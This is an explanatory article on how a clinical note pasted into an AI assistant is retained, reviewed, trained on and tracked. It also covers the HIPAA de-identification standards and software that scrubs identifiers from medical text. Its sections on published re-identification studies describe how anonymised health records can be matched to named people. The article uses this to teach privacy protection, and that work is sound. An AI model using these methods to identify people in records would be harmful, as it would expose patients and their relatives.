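# Should AI Assistants Guard the Privacy of Other People in Documents Users Paste?

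## What happens to a record pasted into an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests written in everyday language. It uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, to compose its answers. People use assistants to summarise, translate, explain and redraft documents, which they paste into the chat or attach as files. These documents, such as a colleague's email, a tenant's complaint or a parent's hospital letter, often concern somebody else. A third party is someone whom the document describes and who is neither the user nor the company running the assistant (the provider). Third parties have usually not agreed to the pasting and may never hear of it.

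Whether an assistant should protect the people described in a pasted record depends partly on what it can protect, which depends on where the text goes. Clinical notes are the best-studied case, because health records have their own privacy rules and researchers have measured how those rules work in practice.

### An invented note

The note below is fictional, and so are its people, clinic and town.

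> Patient: Ruth Dabney. Tel. 555-0142. Seen 12 March 2026, Tarrow Falls Family Clinic, Dr. Colin Pruett. 47-year-old woman, head teacher of the elementary school in Tarrow Falls. Acromegaly, diagnosed 2023, on monthly injections. Reports headaches and tighter rings over two months. Husband HIV-positive, on treatment; patient's own test negative in February. Plan: repeat hormone levels, pituitary MRI, refer to endocrinology.

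Acromegaly is a rare disorder in which the body makes too much growth hormone, so that the hands, feet and face slowly enlarge. Suppose that a receptionist at the clinic pastes the note into an assistant and asks for a referral letter. Dabney and her husband are then both third parties. If Dabney pastes it herself, to find out what the plan means, she is the user, but her husband is still a third party and his diagnosis still goes to the provider. (Dr. Pruett is in the note too, though it reveals little about him beyond his job.)

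In the clinic's files, the note is protected health information (PHI), which means health information tied to an identifiable person and held by an organisation covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The same words on Dabney's own laptop are not PHI, so legal responsibility for a pasted copy depends on where it came from.

Dabney's name and phone number are direct identifiers, details that point to one person by themselves. Her age, job, town and acromegaly are quasi-identifiers, details that each fit many people but together may fit only one. De-identification means changing data so that it no longer counts as identifying a person under a stated legal standard. US health privacy rules offer two such standards, one of them based on a list of details to remove. Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record describes. If the receptionist deletes only the name and phone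 number, any parent at the school could probably still identify the 47-year-old head teacher. Anyone who identifies her also identifies her husband, even though his name was never in the note.

### From the device to the model

The note stays in a text box on the clinic's computer until the receptionist presses send. The browser then transmits it to the provider's servers, where the processing is fairly uniform across products. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes this processing. The provider's software joins the new message to the provider's standing instructions and the earlier part of the chat. The result is the context window, the full text the model uses to produce an answer. It can also include memories, which are either facts the user has asked the assistant to keep or details the provider's software has inferred from past chats.

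So the provider already has Dabney's note when the model first reads it. If the model refuses to discuss a named patient, warns the user, or leaves the husband's HIV out of its answer, that reply is stored in the conversation along with the note. These replies can affect what happens next, but they come too late to prevent the disclosure to the provider.

The order of events depends on how the assistant is hosted, and the one described here is only the usual arrangement. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, mention open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines without sending the text to anyone. They also mention Tinfoil, a company that runs models inside secure hardware enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a processor. Other services add a company to the route. OpenRouter, for example, offers many firms' models through one interface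 and forwards the user's text to those firms.

### What the provider keeps

After the assistant answers, the exchange stays in a log. The table lists the retention periods for consumer accounts, taken from OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) matches the European one on these points.

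| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Stays until the user deletes it, then goes within 30 days | Goes after 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Goes from storage within 30 days of deletion by the user |
| Copies that may last longer | De-identified training content; material under a safety or legal exception | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years | De-identified training data, up to 5 years; chats flagged for policy violations, up to 2 years; feedback, 5 years |
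| Temporary or incognito chat | Goes within 30 days, with safety and legal exceptions; no training | Goes after 72 hours; no training | No training |

Deleting a conversation may not delete every copy of the record. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete a file saved separately, so an attached copy of the note could remain after the chat is gone. Courts can also suspend deletion. In 2025, a court order in OpenAI's litigation with The New York Times required the company to retain consumer chats until September of that year.

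People may read the log. Google has trained reviewers, some of them working for contractors, look at a subset of Gemini chats to judge the answers and suggest better ones. It disconnects the chats from the user's account before contractors see them, which hides the receptionist's identity but leaves Dabney's name in the text. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* report in which contract workers reviewing Meta's chats described routine access to identifying details; the reporters identified at least one person from the material. At OpenAI, authorised staff may open conversations to provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. Both Google and OpenAI ask users not to enter confidential or sensitive material they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, so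 protecting third parties is left largely to the person who pastes the text.

### Training on chats

Providers also use chats to train later models. In the fullest comparison so far, King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and coded them using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default, and found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely.

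The evidence behind "all six" is uneven. Amazon's written policies don't mention training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot and marked the company as "Not Specified" in their summary table. Anthropic used to train only on the chats of people who opted in, but changed its terms in autumn 2025. It describes the new arrangement as a choice, and existing users did have to select a setting to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* classes the arrangement as opt-out because training goes ahead unless the user disables it. OpenAI has not changed its policy. According to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), it trains ChatGPT further on conversations unless the user opts out.

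Small differences in handling could decide whether Dabney's note ends up in a training set. The 2025 policies allowed Google to train on uploaded files but excluded the contents of files uploaded to Microsoft, so a note attached to a Copilot chat would not have been used for training, while a pasted one might have been. Microsoft was also the only one of the six developers to describe removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. King and colleagues want every developer to filter personal data from inputs by default, including uploaded files, but they do not think this would be enough, because the surrounding conversation can still identify a person. A filter that removed Dabney's name and number could easily leave the school, the town and the diagnosis. Developers generally exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer opts in, so a note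 pasted through a clinic's enterprise account is better protected by default than one pasted through a receptionist's personal account.

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them. King and colleagues describe the risk from any one item, such as a single note, as very difficult to estimate but probably not zero. Training on a note is also hard to reverse. Anthropic keeps deleted chats out of future training but cannot remove them from models it has already trained.

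The setting that turns off training is in the user's account, so Dabney cannot change it. Anthropic publishes a separate policy for people who are not its users. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that its services may incidentally process their data, and lists rights to access, correct and delete that data. It describes these rights as limited, and they vary by country. To use any of them, Dabney would first have to find out that the record had been pasted. Google tells European users that it processes "personal data about others" when they supply it, for instance to summarise an email from a named contact. It gives legitimate interests as its legal ground and asks users to respect other people's rights.

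### Memory, connected tools and shared links

An assistant with memory can use the note in later chats. Google warns that, when the feature is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from earlier chats to personalise later ones. If a cousin pastes Dabney's note in March, Gemini could mention Dabney's condition in an answer about a family holiday in June, perhaps while someone else is looking at the screen. Deleting the original chat stops Gemini from using it in this way.

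When an assistant searches the web or works in another company's app, it sends whatever text the task seems to need, and the recipient handles that text under its own policy. Google cautions that Gemini can make mistakes, including sharing data unexpectedly, and that deleting Gemini activity does not delete what other apps have already received. An assistant with access to a mailbox can also retrieve a letter about a third party without anyone pasting it. OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* explains that such data stays with the conversation even after the user disconnects the app.

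Users can also publish a chat by creating a link to it. OpenAI once let search engines index some shared conversations, but withdrew the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also let search engines index shared Nova chats, with the user's name removed. This precaution again protects the account holder but not the other people in the text.

### Outside trackers

Many AI assistants that run in a browser load advertising and analytics code from other companies. In April 2026, Jazlan and colleagues measured what that code collects. They typed one prompt, "pregnancy test near me", into 20 popular chatbots using Chrome and recorded the network traffic. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, the chat's web address, and the test user's name and email, including in scrambled or compressed form.

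Seventeen of the 20 shared information with at least one outside company. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent the prompt and parts of the reply, in readable form, to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay tool. Clarity records what a page displays so that the site's owner can study how visitors use it. Fifteen sent out the chat's web address or another identifier for it. Even without the text, an address lets the recipient connect events to one conversation, and if the chat is open to anyone with the link, the recipient can read it. Page titles from Claude and Manus, which contained a keyword from the prompt, reached Intercom, a customer-support service. A title generated from Dabney's note might well include "acromegaly" or her name.

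The researchers used a four-word prompt and did not test pasted documents, so how much of a long record, such as a clinical note, would reach Clarity is a guess. Gemini contacted no outside company, but only because Google owns the analytics service that Gemini uses. The largest assistants leaked identifiers, keywords and account details, but not whole conversations. Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, and in those sessions the researchers saw no content or identity reach an outside company.

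### Three things "guarding" could mean

People who ask an assistant to protect third parties' privacy may want quite different things, and where the pasted text goes determines which of them the assistant can provide.

One demand is to stop the note, or its identifying parts, from leaving the device. The user can do this, and so can an employer's software or code in the provider's app that checks the text box before anything is sent. A model on the provider's servers can only warn the user after the note arrives. The warning can still help, because a user who deletes the chat promptly may keep it out of later training, but the provider has already received the note.

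Another is to limit what the assistant does with text it already has. It could write the referral letter without the husband's HIV status if the specialist doesn't need it. It could also keep Dabney's name out of a web search, or avoid saving her diagnosis to memory. The model has some control over all of these, but only the provider decides how long to keep the log, who reviews it and whether to use it for training.

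The last is to refuse to help identify someone. Suppose a stranger obtains the note with the names and the phone number removed, pastes it in and asks who the head teacher is. The provider already has the text, but a refusal can still keep the name from the stranger.

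## The two US standards for de-identified health data

A stranger might still be able to identify the head teacher from a stripped copy of the note, depending on what the clinic removed. HIPAA has two standards for deciding whether the clinic has removed enough. Under Safe Harbor, the clinic removes a fixed list of details. Under expert determination, a specialist judges how likely someone is to be able to identify the patient. A note that meets either standard is no longer PHI, and HIPAA no longer restricts who may receive it. The receptionist could then paste it into any assistant, even through a personal account, without violating HIPAA.

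Both standards are in section 164.514(b) of Title 45 of the federal regulations. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, lists the section's last amendment as June 2013, and the text was unchanged in mid-July 2026. The main official explanation is the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). Both texts are about a decade older than ChatGPT.

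### Safe Harbor

In its advice on de-identification policy, the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, a federal advisory body, described Safe Harbor as the more commonly used standard (NCVHS, 2017). The regulation lists 18 categories of detail to remove under Safe Harbor, grouped here for convenience.

| Group | Categories | In Dabney's note |
|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Names; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses | Ruth Dabney; 555-0142 |
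| Places and dates | Areas smaller than a state; parts of dates other than the year, and ages over 89 | Tarrow Falls; 12 March; February |
| Official and account numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers | None |
| Vehicles, devices and internet use | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses | None |
| Body and face | Biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs and similar images | None |
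| Anything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code | Possibly her job |

HHS also counts parts of an identifier, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number, so a receptionist who changes "Ruth Dabney" to "R.D." has not met the standard. The clinic may add a code to identify the patient later, as long as it keeps the key to itself and doesn't derive the code from information about her.

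Only the year of a date may stay. "12 March 2026" becomes "2026", and the month of the HIV test must also be removed, because test dates fall under the same rule. Ages up to 89 can stay, while older ages go into a single category of 90 or over. A birth year that reveals such an age must also change. If a patient born in 1910 received care in 2010, HHS would have the record show a birth year of "on or before 1920".

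As an exception, the clinic may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code, the five-digit US postal code, if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. Otherwise it must write 000. In the 2000 census, 17 of these three-digit areas were too small. HHS expects organisations to check the latest census data instead of relying on the list of those 17.

The 18 categories apply to the patient and also to her relatives, employers and household members. If the note had named Dabney's husband, his name would have to go. His HIV status can stay, because it is health information and not one of the listed identifiers. Dr. Pruett's name can stay as well, since HHS does not require the removal of the names of staff who provide care. It does expect the clinic to consider whether a leftover name could help to identify the patient, and a web search for Pruett would probably lead straight to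 Tarrow Falls. A cautious clinic would end up with something like this:

> Seen 2026. 47-year-old woman, head teacher of an elementary school. Acromegaly, diagnosed 2023, on monthly injections. Reports headaches and tighter rings over two months. Husband HIV-positive, on treatment; patient's own test negative. Plan: repeat hormone levels, pituitary MRI, refer to endocrinology.

It is less clear whether Dabney's job can stay. The open-ended last category covers unique characteristics, and HHS gives the example of a patient whose occupation is listed as "current President of State University". Only one person holds that job, but a state has hundreds of elementary school heads, so Dabney's job is probably not unique by itself.

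Leaving in Dabney's job could still fail Safe Harbor's second requirement. Besides removing the listed details, the clinic must have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient, alone or in combination with other information. HHS defines this as clear and direct knowledge and gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as "former president of the State University". Almost any further detail, such as an age or a state, would identify that patient. In HHS's view, the organisation must have realised this, so it has to make a good-faith effort to remove the occupation. HHS treats a multiple birth that made the news in the same way. The combination of Dabney's job and her rare disease looks close to these examples, and a clinic that noticed it would have to remove or alter one of them.

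The test depends on what the clinic realises, which is a weakness. HHS does not count general awareness of re-identification research as actual knowledge, or expect a clinic to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. A receptionist who deletes the listed items without thinking further may therefore pass more easily than a colleague who considers who else has acromegaly. HHS's phrase "must have concluded" limits how much a clinic can benefit from ignorance, but only in fairly blatant cases.

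### How many people still match

The basic measure of re-identification risk is 1 divided by *k*, where *k* is the number of people who match every detail left in the record. *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (Benitez and Malin, 2010) gives the example of two records for men born in 1955, from a population with exactly two such men. Someone who assigned the two names at random would be right half the time. The formula assumes that the guesser knows which population the record comes from and has no reason to prefer one match over another.

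Suppose that the clinic deletes Dabney's job, and that whoever reads the note knows she lives in a state of 5 million people. If women aged 47 are 0.65% of the population, the state has 32,500 of them. If acromegaly affects 60 people per million, the expected number of cases among these women is

32,500 × 60 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.95

or about two candidates, which gives a guesser a chance of roughly one in two. Both inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration. The calculation also treats the disease as equally common in both sexes and at every age. Doctors mostly diagnose it in middle age, so the true number of candidates could well be higher. At 120 cases per million there would be about four, and at 30 per million about one.

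Two is also only an average. Dabney certainly has the disease, so her risk depends on how many of the other 32,499 women have it too. On the same assumptions, there is a 14% chance that none of them does, which would make her the only match. Averaged over all possible numbers of matches, a guess would be right about 44% of the time. Benitez and Malin average over group sizes in the same way when they estimate the risk for a whole state.

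Restoring one more detail removes most of this protection. Even if one in a hundred of these women ran an elementary school, surely an overestimate, the expected number of other matches would fall to 0.02. The first three digits of a ZIP code, which Safe Harbor permits, could reduce it even further. The smallest area allowed has just over 20,000 residents, of whom about 130 would be women aged 47, and the chance that any of them besides the patient had acromegaly would be under 1%. The population threshold protects a patient reasonably well from someone who knows only her age and sex, but not from someone who also knows she has a rare disease.

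Two candidates may not be much protection either, because the guesser can check both. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (El Emam, Dankar and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a mildly motivated adversary, who tries to verify one match and stops, from a highly motivated one, who tries to verify them all and is limited only by money and practicalities. Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues point out in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* that even an unresolved shortlist can do harm, because suspicion falls on everyone in it. If both women with acromegaly are married, each husband now appears to have an even chance of being HIV-positive.

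### Expert determination

An expert could deal with the rare disease directly. The expert standard requires someone who knows the accepted statistical and scientific methods for making information unidentifiable and has experience using them. The expert must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient from the record, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results that justify the finding.

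No particular degree or certificate makes someone an expert. In an enforcement case, HHS's Office for Civil Rights would review the person's training and experience with de-identification. HHS also gives no number for "very small" risk, because the same data can be safe with one recipient and unsafe with another. The expert therefore has to set a threshold for the people who will receive the data. The regulation sets no expiry date for these findings, but some experts add one because computing power and the supply of outside data keep growing.

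HHS suggests that experts examine three properties of each detail:

- **Replicability** is how consistently a detail stays true of a person. Blood glucose varies from test to test, while a birth date never changes. Dabney's headaches may pass, but the record of her acromegaly will not.
- **Availability** is whether some outside source links the detail to a name, and who can get hold of that source. HHS notes that voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same data could be riskier in North Carolina. There may be no public list of people with acromegaly, but a school's website usually names its head.
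- **Distinguishability** is how far the details single a person out. HHS cites estimates that birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code are unique for about 0.04% of US residents, whereas full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code are unique for more than half.

To link a record to a person, someone needs a distinctive record, a source with names in it, and a way to connect the two. The expert can lower the risk at any of these points. Deleting a detail is called suppression, making it vaguer is generalisation, and replacing it with a slightly wrong value is perturbation. The expert might delete Dabney's job and give her age as "45 to 49". That would make the group of women about five times larger, and about ten of them would have acromegaly.

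The expert decides whether ten is enough. A common approach is *k*-anonymity, which requires every released record to match at least *k* people on the details a recipient could use to identify someone. HHS sets no value for *k*. According to Sweeney and colleagues, government data-sharing policies used to set the minimum group size at 5, and more recent ones set it at 11. The expert could reach 11 by replacing "acromegaly" with "pituitary disorder", but the receptionist wants a referral letter, and an endocrinologist needs to know which disorder the patient has. The patient's exact age matters much less for drafting, and the receptionist can add it afterwards along with the patient's name.

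### Attempts to match records to names

Researchers have tested de-identified health data by trying to put names to the records. The studies below used tables with one row per patient or household, which make it fairly easy to see what details are available for matching. Notes written in prose raise further problems, which a later section covers.

The best-known attempt to re-identify patients came before HIPAA's privacy rules and influenced them. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, learned that Massachusetts was about to share hospital data on state employees widely. The data had no names but included full birth dates, sex and five-digit ZIP codes. Sweeney recalls in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015) that she multiplied 365 birthdays, two sexes and about 78 years of life to get 56,940 possible combinations, while an average ZIP code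 has only about 25,000 residents. She bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and looked up the state's governor, William Weld. His combination was unique both among the 54,805 voters and in the hospital data, so she could identify his hospital record.

Barth-Jones (2012) argues in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the voter list could not have proved the match. It covered only about 55% of the city's residents, so an unregistered man might have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code. He estimates a 62% chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday among the 174 men aged 50 whom the census counted in that ZIP code. In his view, the match was secure because news coverage of Weld's collapse at a graduation ceremony reported the hospital, the date, the tests and the diagnosis.

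The general point about incomplete lists is sound, but 62% looks too low. The calculation counts all 174 men as possible matches, although the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. If about 35% were unregistered, which is Barth-Jones's estimate for adults across the city, the chance that Weld was unique rises to about 85%. Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data* reports Sweeney's reply that she had not needed the hospital news, because the combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for most Americans. In any case, Safe Harbor now limits two of the three details she used, allowing only the year of birth and at most three digits of the ZIP code.

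In a later study of Washington State, Sweeney used news stories to identify patients in hospital data. For $50 she bought a file of 648,384 hospital stays from 2011, without names or street addresses. She searched local newspapers for stories about people in hospital, most of them after road accidents, and noted their ages, home towns, hospitals and injuries. She got birth dates and ZIP codes from public records. Of 81 people in these stories, 35 (43%) matched exactly one hospital record. A reporter chose 14 of the 35 to telephone and reached eight, and all eight matches were correct. Ten of the 35 records contained other sensitive information, such as sexually transmitted infections or drug dependency, and most of these records were for car crashes.

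This result doesn't measure how well Safe Harbor works, because HIPAA does not bind states when they publish hospital data, and the Washington file included five-digit ZIP codes, patients' ages in months and the month of discharge. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues provide a better test in *Risks to Patient Privacy*. They tried the same method on data from Maine and Vermont, before and after reducing it to what Safe Harbor allows. In Maine, unique matches fell from 69 of 244 people in the news (28.3%) to eight (3.2%). In Vermont, they fell from 16 of 47 (34%) to five (10.6%), though five people are too few for a precise rate. Removing places and dates prevented most of the matches, but Safe Harbor leaves diagnosis codes in place, and an unusual injury can still identify a patient.

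Studies that consider only demographic details produce much lower figures. Benitez and Malin used census counts to estimate how many people in each state are unique on the demographic details Safe Harbor allows, which they took to be birth year, sex and race. Even in the worst case, where an attacker has a complete list of the state's residents, only 0.01% to 0.25% of people were unique. They ran the same estimate for limited data sets, a separate HIPAA arrangement that lets researchers receive full dates, towns and ZIP codes if they agree in writing not to identify anyone. Without the protection of that agreement, 10% to 60% of people would be exposed. Real voter lists are less complete than the list assumed in the worst case. For Safe Harbor data, the estimated cost of the lists per successful match ranged from nothing in North Carolina to $17,000 in West Virginia.

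The lowest rate comes from a test that Kwok, Davern and colleagues published in 2011 as *Harder Than You Think*. They tried to re-identify real records that met Safe Harbor and, as Sweeney and colleagues report, correctly identified 0.013%, or about one in 7,700. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues reviewed 14 published attacks in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011) and, by Sweeney's account, presented the test as the only verified attack on data that met HIPAA's standard. She objects that the test merely repeated her attack on Weld after Safe Harbor had removed the details that made it work. That is a fair criticism of how far the figure generalises, but the test is still good evidence that the old attack no longer works.

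The environmental health study by Sweeney and colleagues is at the other extreme. Researchers had measured pollutants in 50 California homes and recorded details of the houses and their occupants. Part of the team prepared a version of the data that met Safe Harbor, and two colleagues who had not seen the names tried to recover them. The two knew from published papers which communities had taken part. They used the level of one air pollutant to tell the rural homes from the urban ones, then separated two urban neighbourhoods by whether people owned or rented. They matched room counts and floor area to property tax records, which cost $35, and matched age, sex, ethnicity and moving date to a commercial people-search service. In one neighbourhood they correctly named eight of 32 participants, which is the source of the often-quoted 25%. When the data gave birth years only in ranges of a decade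 or two, they named one of the 32.

These rates, from 0.013% to 43%, measure different risks. The low figures describe a typical record and an attacker who knows only basic demographics, so anyone with a common combination of age and sex is hard to single out. The newspaper studies begin with people whose accidents were reported in the press. Such people are unusual, but an employer or a neighbour often knows as much about an ordinary patient. The California attackers had details of the houses that voter lists don't include, and they knew which few streets to search. *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2019) therefore begins a risk assessment by asking which details in the data also appear in outside sources. In Dabney's note, her job and diagnosis matter far more than her age and sex, so the demographic studies would lead the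 clinic to underestimate the risk.

### Choosing a standard

Safe Harbor, which HHS intended to be simple, best suits an organisation with many routine records and no statistician. Staff can apply the list without modelling, and an auditor can check most of it by reading the result. The Maine and Vermont results suggest that it removes most of the risk even when the attacker knows a lot about the patient. Deven McGraw, then deputy director for health information privacy in the HHS Office for Civil Rights, defended the standards on this basis in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, arguing that critics who demand zero risk misunderstand what de-identification is for. But the parts of Safe Harbor that matter most for an unusual patient, the open-ended category and the actual-knowledge test, are also the hardest to audit.

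Expert determination is the stronger choice when a record contains something rare, or when the recipient needs details that Safe Harbor removes. For example, a study of how soon patients return to hospital is impossible if dates are reduced to the year. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* shows what detail an expert can preserve. It describes the preparation of several years of insurance claims for a public prediction contest, the Heritage Health Prize, with the estimated re-identification risk kept at or below that of Safe Harbor. The paper acknowledges that the changes to the data may have made the contest's target harder to reach. An expert also costs money, and the organisation must be able to show HHS the analysis on request. An auditor then has to assess the expert's reasoning without an official threshold, and two competent experts could reasonably disagree.

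HHS describes determinations that cover the method used to produce the data as well as the data itself. An expert could in principle approve a procedure or a piece of software for one clinic and one recipient, and staff could then use it every day. This would be more practical than hiring a statistician to review every note a receptionist wants to paste.

Neither standard is easy to apply to free text. HHS applies the Safe Harbor list to prose as well as databases, so the clinic must remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, if it is recognisable as one. In one of HHS's examples, a new patient's notes contain "Newark, NJ" with nothing to indicate whether this is the patient's home, a previous clinic or the scene of a car accident, and HHS allows the phrase to stay. In another, a free-text field mentions that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, and the clinic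 must remove this. HHS also mentions "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio.

An expert can count how many patients in a table share an age, a sex and a ZIP code. That doesn't work for Dabney's note, which has no column for "tighter rings" or for a husband's diagnosis, and the next patient's note will contain different identifying details. Under either standard, a hospital must first find such details in the prose, and one with millions of notes can only do that with software.

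## How software finds and replaces identifiers in clinical notes

Scrubbing means automatically finding identifiers in text and removing or replacing them. Most research has focused on finding them, but the choice of replacement also matters because it affects how useful the note remains and can partly hide identifiers the software missed.

### Finding the identifiers

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes DeidSharp, an open-source toolkit that combines the main kinds of detector. The detectors run side by side on the same note, and each reports the position and type of every identifier it finds.

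The simplest detectors are patterns, which are rules about the shape of an identifier. In Dabney's note, a phone rule would find "555-0142" and a date rule would find "12 March 2026". A month on its own, such as "February", is harder to find because a rule that matches any month would also match the verb "may". Patterns don't work for names, because names have no fixed shape.

A dictionary detector compares the words in a note with lists. DeidSharp uses US Census lists of names and places, which would probably contain Ruth, Dabney, Colin and Pruett. They would not contain Tarrow Falls, and real notes contain many local nicknames for wards and clinics that no national list includes. Lists also cause false alarms. Head is a surname, so the software could remove "head" from "head teacher". A second list of words to ignore would prevent this, but the software might then miss a real Dr. Head.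 Burkin found that when a language model was also searching, the Census lists caught only two or three more identifiers and caused many false alarms, and left them out of every configuration with a language model.

DeidSharp can also search the note for the exact name, phone number, address and date of birth in Dabney's clinic record. This would catch her surname even if no dictionary had it, but not a misspelling of it. It would also miss a relative's name unless the record listed that relative, perhaps as an emergency contact. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a similar method in regular use, with a database of known names taken from the hospital's own data. Burkin could not test the lookup, because the test notes came without patient records.

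A trained model finds identifiers from context. DeidSharp uses a version of RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that labels words and does not write text. It was trained on hospital notes in which people had marked the identifiers. A model of this kind labels each word as the start of an identifier, the continuation of one, or neither. The phrase "elementary school in" suggests that a place name follows, so the model could find Tarrow Falls without having seen the name before. It may do worse at a clinic whose notes differ from the ones it was trained on.

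The last detector is a large language model. DeidSharp has it return only a list of identifiers and their types, because a model that rewrote the whole note to replace them could change a dose or drop a sentence. Ordinary code then looks for each listed phrase in the note and ignores any that the model invented or reworded. The prompt includes forty short fictional notes with the correct answers. Because the model can use the whole sentence as context, it should recognise "February" as the date of a test. In Burkin's tests, the language model found more identifiers than any other single detector, and the trained model's main contribution was place names.

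None of these detectors looks for acromegaly or for a husband's HIV status. DeidSharp also deliberately keeps ages under 90 and years given without a month or day, since Safe Harbor allows them. Dabney's job would probably stay in the note too. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026), which describes a scrubbing system built at Stanford, leaves occupations out of its scoring because Safe Harbor does not list them. Even if the software made no errors, the note would therefore still describe a 47-year-old head teacher with a rare disease.

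### When the detectors disagree

DeidSharp removes anything that any detector reports, so if the trained model marks "Tarrow Falls" and the language model does not, the name is still removed. If a detector crashes, the toolkit returns no note, because the crash would otherwise look the same as finding no identifiers.

Removing whatever any detector finds deletes more harmless text than taking a vote, but a vote can miss many more names. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining detectors. On a large collection of company emails, removing whatever any of 13 detectors found left 152 names in the text, while removing only what two detectors agreed on left 1,816.

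To reduce false alarms, DeidSharp has an optional step that shows the language model each doubtful phrase in context and restores those the model classifies as non-identifiers. The language model can overrule only the trained model, and never on a place or an organisation, because in development it had rejected the names of real hospitals and units. Burkin also had the language model check its own list of identifiers, but it was much worse at confirming them than at finding them, and removed about a quarter of the true ones.

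Detectors can also agree that something is a date but mark different parts of it. Combining everything they marked solves this, unless they all miss the same part. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes a tool that uses regular date formats to extend a partly recognised date to its full length. Without this step, software that missed the year in "28 December 2026" and moved the date forward by ten days would produce "7 January 2026", a year too early.

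As a last check, DeidSharp can search the finished text for the patient's known details and block its release if any remain. Burkin did not test this step either.

### What to put in place of an identifier

Most tools replace an identifier with either a label for its type or a realistic fake value, called a surrogate. If the software left a blank instead, a reader might not be able to tell whether a name, a town or a date was missing.

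| In Dabney's note | Typed label | Surrogate or shifted date |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Dabney | [PATIENT] | Helen Marsh |
| 555-0142 | [PHONE] | 555-0187 |
| 12 March 2026 | [DATE] | 31 January 2026 |
| Tarrow Falls | [LOCATION] | Milbrook |
| February | [DATE] | December or January |

For a referral letter, labels are probably better than invented names. The assistant can draft the letter around "[PATIENT]", and the receptionist can fill in the name afterwards. A letter that uses an invented name, such as Helen Marsh, looks finished, so someone might send it without correcting the name.

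Researchers who want to analyse thousands of notes have different needs, because much of their software is designed for ordinary text. Maier and colleagues ran several such programs on medical letters whose identifiers had been replaced with either surrogates or labels. A program that recognises names performed far better with surrogates, largely because it never identified "[PERSON]" as a name, while one that sorts passages into sections did slightly better with labels.

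Dates need more care than names, because doctors use the time between events. TIDE 2.0 moves every date in a patient's record forwards or backwards by the same number of days, between 3 and 180. In the table, Dabney's dates are moved back by 40 days. If she had an MRI scan on 26 March, the scrubbed record would put it on 14 February, still two weeks after the visit.

A vague date such as "February" has no single day to shift, so MedDeID treats it as a range, here 1 to 28 February. Moving both ends back by 40 days gives 23 December to 19 January, so the replacement has to cover two months. In a test by its developers, MedDeID made faulty replacements for 0.8% of dates and ages in hospital text and 3.0% in primary care text, even though people had already marked them correctly. However good the software is, anyone who learns the true date of one event can work out the shift, and then every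 other date in the record.

TIDE 2.0 computes its date shifts and surrogates from the original values and a secret key, so the hospital does not have to store a table linking real names to fake ones. The key needs the same protection the table would have needed, because someone who stole it could run candidate names through the same calculation and see which one produced a fake name such as "Helen Marsh". TIDE 2.0 also encrypts record numbers without changing their length, so an eight-digit number becomes another eight-digit number.

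### One patient, several documents

Suppose the clinic scrubs three documents: Dabney's note, her MRI report and the endocrinologist's reply. If the software picks a new surrogate for her name in each document, they will seem to describe three different women. If it shifts each document's dates separately, the scan may appear to come before the visit when Dr. Pruett ordered it. Researchers could not then study how her treatment went.

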